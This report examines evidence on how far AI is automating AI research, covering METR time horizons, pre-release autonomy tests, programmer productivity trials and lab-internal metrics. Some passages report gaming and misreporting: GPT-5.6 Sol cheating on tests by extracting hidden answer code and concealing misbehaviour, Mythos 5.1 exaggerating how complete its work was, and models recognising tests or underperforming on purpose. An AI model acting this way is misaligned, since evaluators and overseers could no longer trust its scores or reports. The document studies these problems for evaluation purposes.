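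The difficulty of a task for AI rises unevenly with the time it takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily with longer tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the easier range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and early 2025. This may explain some of the rapid growth in those years, but it can't explain the growth since then, which took place on longer tasks.

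The 80 percent horizons are disputed as well. Most of METR's alternative curves made them longer, in some cases twice as long, while *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are about ten times too long. If so, AI would take a year longer to reach 80 percent reliability on month-long tasks.

### Whether the pace will hold

The same analysis fitted four growth curves to the January data. All four fitted the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR chose exponential growth because, in the data up to March 2025, it fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. But METR's author thinks there is a good argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential, since an AI system that could do everything people can would have no upper limit on its horizon. In one forecasting model, changing the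 assumptions about this acceleration moves the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, predicted that growth in task length would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of labs' computing budgets. Spending on it could grow very quickly only while it was a small part of the budget. The tenfold annual growth that METR reported in November shows no sign of this slowdown, although a rate averaged over many models could hide a recent change.

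A different objection is that METR's method understates progress. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that requiring the same success rate at every task length makes AI look further from human level than it is. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a model could match them on those tasks while completing fewer than half. The analysis compared AI with people at each length and estimated that AI would reach human level on METR's tasks in early 2026, or late 2026 with a stronger human comparison. Its author didn't think the human data were good enough to give an accurate date, but METR's November results on coding and optimisation fit the later one fairly well.

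An early test of extrapolation also came out reasonably well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* revisits its author's January 2026 prediction of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. The author decided this was too conservative when Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only weeks later. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to the original prediction, but on harder tasks than the author had in mind.

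## Tests of autonomy before a model is released

Until recently, a time horizon was enough to show that a new model couldn't do AI R&D alone. In November 2025 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 minutes to just under six hours. An agent that fails half of all three-hour tasks can't run a lab's research, and METR judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. By the autumn of 2026 METR still thought that new models probably couldn't fully automate AI R&D, but it had to rely much more on other kinds of evidence.

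### How the tests work

Testers start with tasks that resemble a lab's own work and that a computer can score. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, has seven, including one to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR's recent reviews use the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. In one track of the original competition, entrants start from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and try to beat the record time for reaching a loss of 3.28.

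METR (2026) gives several reasons to be cautious about using the speedrun as evidence. The best tricks may have been in the models' training data, and the public record shows only the ideas that worked. Training GPT-2 on eight processors is also very different from training a model a thousand times larger, and initial training is only one part of AI R&D.

The next step is to compare the model with people, and the result can depend on how much time each side gets. For RE-Bench, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. A lab that allowed only two hours per task could have concluded that its model was better than its researchers.

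METR (2026) has since tried comparing agents and people by cost. It defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and a person make equal progress on the same problem. Suppose that with $100 each, an agent makes a program 20 percent faster and a programmer makes it 5 percent faster, but with $5,000 each they both make it 40 percent faster. The agent's expenditure horizon is then $5,000, and with a larger budget the programmer would do better. A lab faces a similar choice when it decides whether to spend money on staff or on computing. But the measure works only for problems where progress can be scored with a number.

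Testers also have to get the model's best performance. For a June 2026 review of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold (METR, 2026). Versions with fewer safeguards are useful because a refusal can look like a lack of ability. The raw reasoning helps testers tell whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because it misunderstood the instructions.

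Finally, someone has to judge from the scores whether the model can write and improve software unaided. This is fairly easy while the model still fails tasks much simpler than a researcher's job, but it is no longer easy once the model gets nearly everything on the tests right.

### Tests that no longer set a limit

The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for a limited time in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This was at the limit of what METR could measure. (Anthropic has since released its largest models in two forms that share the same underlying model. Fable is for general use, and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users.)

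METR also gave Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution, so the model could not have memorised it. According to *METR*, a web page summarising the organisation's part in the tests, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. An experienced research engineer would have needed several days to a week to come up with, test and implement these ideas. But the model was a poor judge of which ideas were good, tested its hypotheses too little and was overconfident in its conclusions.

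In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved. It still failed occasionally because it misread detailed instructions, but METR could not set an upper limit and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so.

METR nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. One reason was that, in a separate and more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR also thought the results were consistent with a model roughly on the existing trend, and a little additional information from Anthropic supported this. It said a more confident assessment would require more time, evaluations and information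 from Anthropic.

The argument from trends is reasonable for most new models. If the last model was far from automating research and the new one is only a normal step better, it is probably still some way from doing so. But the argument is weakest when a model makes an unusually large advance, which is when a warning matters most. The tests did not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, so METR depended partly on Anthropic to tell it whether the model had made such an advance.

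METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol later that month showed that even a numerical result could be almost meaningless. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

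| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At the pace METR reported in November, that difference equals more than 16 months of progress. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is almost six working years.

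METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that Sol could not fully automate AI R&D on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Both of METR's June verdicts therefore depended on the trend and on information from the model's developer.

### The September reviews

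METR collected more kinds of evidence for Claude Mythos 5.1. On September 1, METR (2026) listed its main sources as the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with a member of an Anthropic team that studies AI R&D, and what METR already knew about trends and earlier models. METR had access to the model for ten business days and supplemented these sources with its own tests on three tasks: the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, an open-ended research project called Sunlight, and a set of conceptual arguments called LMCA.

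Mythos 5.1 was much better at the speedrun than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on Sunlight and LMCA, which require more judgment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the lab's tests of the model, includes METR's full findings. METR was also more confident about the upper limit of the model's ability because of a source it could not disclose, so readers cannot check this part of the argument.

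METR argued that a good result in the speedrun isn't enough because much of AI R&D gives researchers less feedback, and that feedback is more expensive. A speedrun attempt takes minutes, so an agent can try many ideas and keep whatever works. A lab can't do this with training runs that last for months, so it needs people who can predict which ideas are worth trying. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level at these predictions and probably couldn't fully and reliably automate projects that take several weeks, although it would noticeably speed up researchers.

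This conclusion depends on how much of a lab's research needs that kind of foresight. If experiments on small models, which take little compute, predict the results of large ones well, an agent with mediocre judgment could compensate by trying far more ideas. METR described its view as tentative.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. METR (2026) again had ten business days of access and ran five tasks, including the speedrun and LMCA. It tried to determine whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was being developed. No test of Opus 5.5 could answer the second question, because it concerns what happened inside Anthropic before the model was finished.

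Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 described the model's AI R&D abilities as equal to or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, and said outside testing was consistent with this.

METR recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, the day after Opus 5.5 was released, and published them on November 9. METR (2026) found the model a "substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The main evidence was the model's strong performance in the speedrun, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D.

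In less than a year, METR went from a fairly clear measurement to a judgment that combined a few tests with interviews, trends and the lab's own figures. The newer reviews drew on more information, and METR was open about its uncertainty. But outsiders could question the 2025 verdict by examining the tasks and rerunning the model, while the newer reviews are harder to check because they rely partly on confidential interviews.

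### How Anthropic reaches its own verdict

Anthropic has similarly stopped giving much weight to its automated AI R&D tests, because its recent models beat the best human results on many of them. It did not run the tests on Mythos 5.1. The main evidence that this model couldn't replace researchers was that it hadn't seemed close to doing so when staff used it extensively before its release.

Staff found that Mythos 5.1 often presented guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, and ignored important instructions. It sometimes repeated actions that weren't working and occasionally destroyed its own work. Short tests can easily miss these faults.

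Such impressions are hard to turn into a reliable measurement, however. METR did not think Anthropic's February 2026 risk report adequately supported its conclusion about Opus 4.6, which rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and noted that people are generally bad at estimating how much AI helps them. In a later Anthropic survey, technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that overall progress had less than doubled, and METR suspected that the staff had overestimated their own productivity gains.

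Anthropic has also built a harder test, CoBench, from problems its engineers have already solved. The model sees the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages as they were at some point in the past, and has to work out the cause of a fault. Another model compares its answer with the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored less than that. A score above 85 percent would not prove that a model could replace them, since finding the cause of a fault is only part of a researcher's job.

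Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower on CoBench than Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the result might be an artifact of the test, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 tended to carry out shorter investigations. That may well be right, but it means Anthropic believed its staff over the test when the two conflicted. It would be worrying if the lab did the same after a model passed 85 percent.

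Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that Anthropic's verdicts on new models are "ultimately a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the new model feels like a large enough step. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions but disputes the one on Mythos 5.2's contribution to AI R&D. Mowshowitz also asks what higher number on the biology tests would have changed the verdict. CoBench, which is used for AI R&D, does have a number fixed in advance, but it can only provide evidence against the conclusion that a model could replace staff.

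### Tests at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has used a test similar to CoBench. It collected 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day, and asked GPT-5, released in August 2025, to diagnose them. Google DeepMind instead tested its Gemini 2.5 models that year on tasks from RE-Bench.

A test built from a lab's own problems resembles the work that the lab might automate, but outsiders can't repeat it or compare the result with another lab's. Outsiders can repeat a public test such as RE-Bench, but its tasks are less like a lab's daily work, and a model may have seen them in training. Chan and colleagues add that neither kind of test would show whether automation speeds up AI capabilities more than safety research, or whether people can still oversee the work.

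Outside evaluation is also uneven across developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 model evaluation reports that METR produced in partnership with developers, all with either OpenAI or Anthropic.

### How a test can give false reassurance

METR's scaffold may get less out of a model than everyday products do. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, argues that much of the improvement in AI programming between April and December 2025 came from scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex, and criticizes METR for not testing with them. If so, METR's results for that period measure weaker systems than the ones programmers were using. Giving testers the scaffold that the lab's own engineers use would be a fairly easy remedy, and OpenAI's Codex guide for outside assessors was a step in that direction.

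The shortage of hard tasks was foreseeable. METR (2025), a progress report from November of that year, noted that most of METR's tasks took people eight hours or less and that models could already complete many of them. METR was building longer ones. Seven months later, even the hardest 38 tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. The forum post called for tasks that take people between 16 hours and five days, but these would still be shorter than the several-week projects that METR's verdicts concern.

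Having only ten business days for testing makes this worse. An agent might finish a project in that time that would take a person a month, but METR would also have to repeat the project, try different scaffolds and check for cheating. Running short tasks and extrapolating is much easier. That approach is defensible, but it leaves the testers guessing about faults that appear only in long projects.

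The version that METR tests can also differ from the one the lab later uses. METR tested early versions of both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2, and further training may improve a model after that. METR's findings can be out of date before anyone outside reads them. Its observations on Mythos 5.2 were 47 days old when it published them, and at the pace METR reported in November, time horizons grow by about a third in 47 days. By the time those observations came out, METR had already published its broader assessment of research at Anthropic, which drew on far more internal information.

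Test results may also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested or deliberately underperforms. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of the model's choices being affected by recognising a test in 43 percent of the transcripts from one set of behaviour tests on Mythos 5.2.

METR depends on the labs for much of the information it needs to detect these problems. In 2025 OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, which made METR (2025) more confident that its test results weren't misleading. METR takes no payment for these evaluations, but Anthropic could review and edit its September summaries before METR signed off on the final text. OpenAI could legally block any conclusions about Sol that relied on confidential information. METR changed none of its conclusions at OpenAI's request, but warned the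 public not to treat the evaluation of Sol as robust formal oversight.

### What the tests caught

The tests found weaknesses that were fairly consistent across models. Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all showed poor judgment in open-ended research, and the Anthropic researcher whom METR interviewed about Mythos 5.1 had the same impression from using it. A lab that wants to know what still prevents models from developing software unaided could learn more from this pattern than from an overall score.

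METR and OpenAI also found that Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior. OpenAI discovered some of the incidents by monitoring its internal use of the model, then shared them with METR. METR found this discovery of misbehavior reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious faults.

The speedrun may have provided a warning sign. On September 1, METR wrote that Mythos 5.1's result was consistent with an above-trend increase in some of the abilities that matter for AI R&D. This was about nine weeks before METR published its finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up. But the warning may have come too late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15, almost seven weeks before the speedrun result became public, were already past the lab's early warning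 threshold.

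## Trials and field studies of programmers using AI

Trials and field studies measure how AI changes the output of programmers doing their normal work, which pre-release tests do not. Researchers call the factor by which AI raises output "uplift", and its size depends heavily on which output they count. These studies are more realistic than benchmarks but slower, so newer models have usually replaced the ones studied by the time results appear.

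### A trial that found a slowdown

The best-known trial ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects averaging more than a million lines of code (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They had contributed to these projects for five years on average.

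Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. If programmers had chosen for themselves, they might have saved AI for the tasks that suited it, making it look more helpful than it was. The programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

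AI made them slower. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer.

Screen recordings help to explain why AI slowed the programmers down. With AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI is more helpful.

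Their paper also contained a warning that got less attention than the 19 percent figure. In early tests on several of the same projects, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often write the core of a fix, but they left out tests and documentation or broke the project's style rules. The researchers called this immense progress over one or two years and thought AI might soon speed up programmers even on projects like these.

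### Felt speed and measured speed

The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had needed 80 minutes with it, but they had needed 119. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

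The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer than others, so their error was specifically about AI, not about estimating time in general. Some said working with AI took less effort, and perhaps easier work feels faster.

This is a problem for any lab that asks its staff how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about the value of their work, since people can use AI to quickly do things that were hardly worth doing, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small set of data. The median answers to three versions of this question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

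The median survey respondent estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable by March 2025. METR's trial, which was running that month, found a slowdown. Both results can be true, because the people and the work were different, but the trial is a good reason to distrust the respondents' recollections. METR's own staff, who presumably knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Subtracting the trial's gap of 40 percentage points between felt and measured speed would not reliably correct today's surveys, because METR knows of no other study that has compared the two in the same people, and the tools have changed a great deal since.

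### The follow-up and its missing comparison group

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) why they did not trust the results.

METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time returning programmers took by 18 percent, with an interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. Both intervals include zero effect. Some people nevertheless announced that METR had found an 18 percent gain, a misreading that the blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) corrects.

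The main problem was that a growing share of programmers refused to do half of their work without AI, as the trial required. This hides some of the speed-up. If AI saves seven programmers 10 percent of their time and three others 50 percent, the average saving is 22 percent. If those three refuse to take part, the trial finds a saving of only 10 percent.

Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had also kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. A few such tasks could have changed the result considerably. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of these. If people gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones made working without AI look faster than it was.

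Finally, some programmers ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to say how long any one task took. Suppose someone starts an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes, then spends 20 minutes checking the agent's code. If they report an hour, and the task would have taken an hour by hand, the trial records no gain, even though they also did 40 minutes of other work.

METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but it is hard to say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a time saving of 6 percent overall, and 12 percent on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half of the data was missing and resembled the most favourable results in the sample, which raised the saving to about 20 percent. This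 assumption was deliberately generous, but it can't account for tasks unlike any in the trial, such as one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI.

In early 2025, METR could find experienced programmers willing to do half of their tasks without AI. Within a year, a growing share turned down paid work on their own projects rather than accept that condition. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. These refusals are stronger evidence that programmers value AI than survey answers would be, because the programmers gave up money to keep using it.

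Programmers' refusals to join the later METR trial don't prove that AI made them faster. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, and most participants in the first trial had liked AI tools that were slowing them down. But the refusals were probably the earliest warning sign this trial could have given, because refusals become visible during recruitment, long before a trial produces an estimate. They indicated how much programmers relied on AI, but not whether AI could work without them.

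METR has since tried methods that don't require people to work without AI. METR (2026) used records of seven staff members' work with agents in January 2026 to estimate that AI sped up the tasks they used it on by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The researcher called this a soft upper bound on the overall productivity gain, because people choose tasks that suit the agent, and doing those tasks ten times as fast doesn't make anyone ten times as productive.

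A newer design compares two models. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task and didn't measure how much either model helps compared with working by hand. But METR could repeat the experiment with every new model, so it is a more promising source of warnings than a trial that developers are reluctant to join.

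### Twice as many code changes

Field studies avoid the problem of refusals by using records of what programmers did anyway. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year.

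They succeeded in the tenth month. The average programmer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so programmers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Other things had changed at the company too, so He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among programmers whose AI use had stayed the same. This gave a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times as many pull requests. That estimate is probably too low if better models or automated reviewers helped everyone at once, since the method removes gains that both groups shared. The true effect could lie anywhere between the two estimates. The researchers regard the company as close to a best case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

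AI adoption raised output by about 44 percent in projects started since 2022. In older projects the gain was only 12 percent and could have been due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed people down on large, mature projects.

The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company also turned to AI for reviewing, and the share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which people left written comments fell from 39 to 21 percent. Programmers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, which is reassuring, though this measure would miss faults that take longer to appear.

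By the end of the study, the company was labelling about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-written, and nearly a third of all pull requests had no human reviewer. People still chose the work and started the agents, but the company was moving towards unaided development, which the doubled output alone would not have shown.

### From more code to finished software

Code is only useful once somebody has checked it, combined it with the rest of a product and released it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of AI's effect remains after these stages, using records of more than 100,000 programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It covers autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work independently until a task is done. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

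| Output | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Someone who counted lines of code would therefore think AI had transformed programming, while someone who counted releases would see a 30 percent improvement. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a formula for how a gain at one stage carries over to the next:

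G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

A is the factor by which output rises at one stage, and G is the resulting factor at the next stage if people there work as much as before. θ (theta) measures how heavily the next stage depends on what it receives, and ρ (rho) measures how easily extra input can replace human work. The values that best fit the results for autocomplete were 0.75 for θ and −3 for ρ, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

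With these values, doubling the output of one stage raises the output of the next by 43 percent. A tenfold increase raises it by 59 percent, and larger increases add little more. Five such steps separate lines of code from releases, so even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 percent if AI helped with nothing else. Demirer and colleagues measured a 10 percent gain for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Agents that work alongside programmers raised releases by 20 percent, probably because they also help with later stages. If AI takes over review and release too, this limit no longer applies, and the output of finished software could rise suddenly, as Amdahl's law allows.

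Other data support the idea that review is limiting output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 companies, found that reviews took longer and more changes needed revision after companies adopted agents. Demand may be another limit. Demirer and colleagues found that monthly releases of new iPhone apps rose from at most 50,000 in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps did not rise.

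The GitHub estimates may overstate the effect of AI, because people tend to adopt new tools when they are busy. Programmers who started using Docker, a tool without AI, made 23 percent more commits in the long run. Even if all of that increase came from being busy, it would explain only a small part of the 180 percent increase with AI.

Researchers also had trouble finding programmers who didn't use AI. Demirer and colleagues compared AI users with similar programmers from a year earlier, because many apparent non-users might have been using AI privately. In a study of one company by He and colleagues, only 36 people worked without AI after the release of Opus 4.6, too few to show reliably whether the new model had helped the others.

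### How far the evidence lagged behind the models

The table compares the models in each study with those that were available when the researchers published it.

| Study | Data collected | Newest models covered | Published | Newer model by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, first trial | February to June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (main tool) | July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Becker and colleagues, follow-up | From August 2025 | Models of late 2025 | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
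| Demirer and colleagues, AI agents | February to December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| He and colleagues | January 2024 to April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 |

Academic journals can be slower still. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a 2026 paper in *Science* that estimated AI was helping to write a third of new software functions in the United States at the end of 2024.

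METR published its first trial within weeks of the last tasks, but the result went out of date because the tools improved so quickly. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Demirer and colleagues found that the output of early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then rose sharply. By early 2026, anyone citing the trial's 19 percent slowdown was describing tools from before this change. The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues appeared six months after the model's release, in the same month that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic passed 80 percent.

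The studies are also difficult to combine into a trend. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used only five. A 19 percent slowdown on tasks in 2025 and a doubling of pull requests in 2026 are on different scales, so nobody can extrapolate from them.

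The records behind these studies can give much earlier warning than the finished studies. At the company He and colleagues examined, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose most steeply after the release of Opus 4.5. Managers could have followed that rise and the decline in human review month by month, while outsiders had to wait until July to learn of them.

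## Records of AI research speed inside the labs

A lab can track week by week how AI affects the lab's research, long before an outside study appears. In 2026 the three leading labs all published some of their records on this. Anthropic and OpenAI reported that AI was speeding up their research, while Google DeepMind found no significant change.

### What each lab counts

| Lab | Measure | Earlier | Later |
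|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | Code per engineer per day | 1x (2024) | 8x (second quarter of 2026) |
| Anthropic | R&D work that AI did with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Agent-workdays per human workday | Below 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) |
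| OpenAI | Two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that needed a human to steer or contribute | Not published | 88% (October 2026) |

Anthropic's figure for the share of its code written by AI counts only lines that reached production. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. The supervision figure comes closest to measuring unaided development, and it rose from almost nothing to a quarter of the work in five months.

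Anthropic also tests research skills directly. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

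Judgment is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time.

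According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's agents run for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, or 24.8 hours for every eight, including time from agents that other agents start. This measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve. Four agents that spend a day failing at the same task would add four agent-workdays. Still, total agent time was below total human time until June, so it more than tripled within about three months.

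OpenAI also reported that researchers were posting fewer questions in one of its main internal channels for technical help. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for helping researchers troubleshoot experiments, and one team ended its sessions so it could work on other improvements. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot.

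The completion rate OpenAI reported in November is more informative because it measures finished work. It ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The overall rate rose to 46 percent, which may understate the improvement because researchers give agents harder work as the agents get better.

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that its internal capability index had kept rising steadily. It credited an above-trend result for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. If only 12 percent of code changes need no human, and the rest take as long as before, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 1.14 times, which would be hard to detect in any index.

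In an interview published on November 29, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, using the term loosely for AI that helps build its successors. The lab may have changed in the weeks after the October measurement, or he may have meant a contribution too small to show in the index. The measurement is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but it could be out of date.

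### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic is the only lab whose research speed outsiders have assessed in such depth. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The assessors saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive access to the models.

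Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to tasks where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. The team would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models by date and found that the slope after October 2025 was 1.9 times as steep as the slope before it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

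That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lewis identified this weakness in such indexes, where the distance between two scores depends on a curve that somebody chose. The index alone therefore can't rule out that progress has hardly sped up, and METR relied on other evidence as well.

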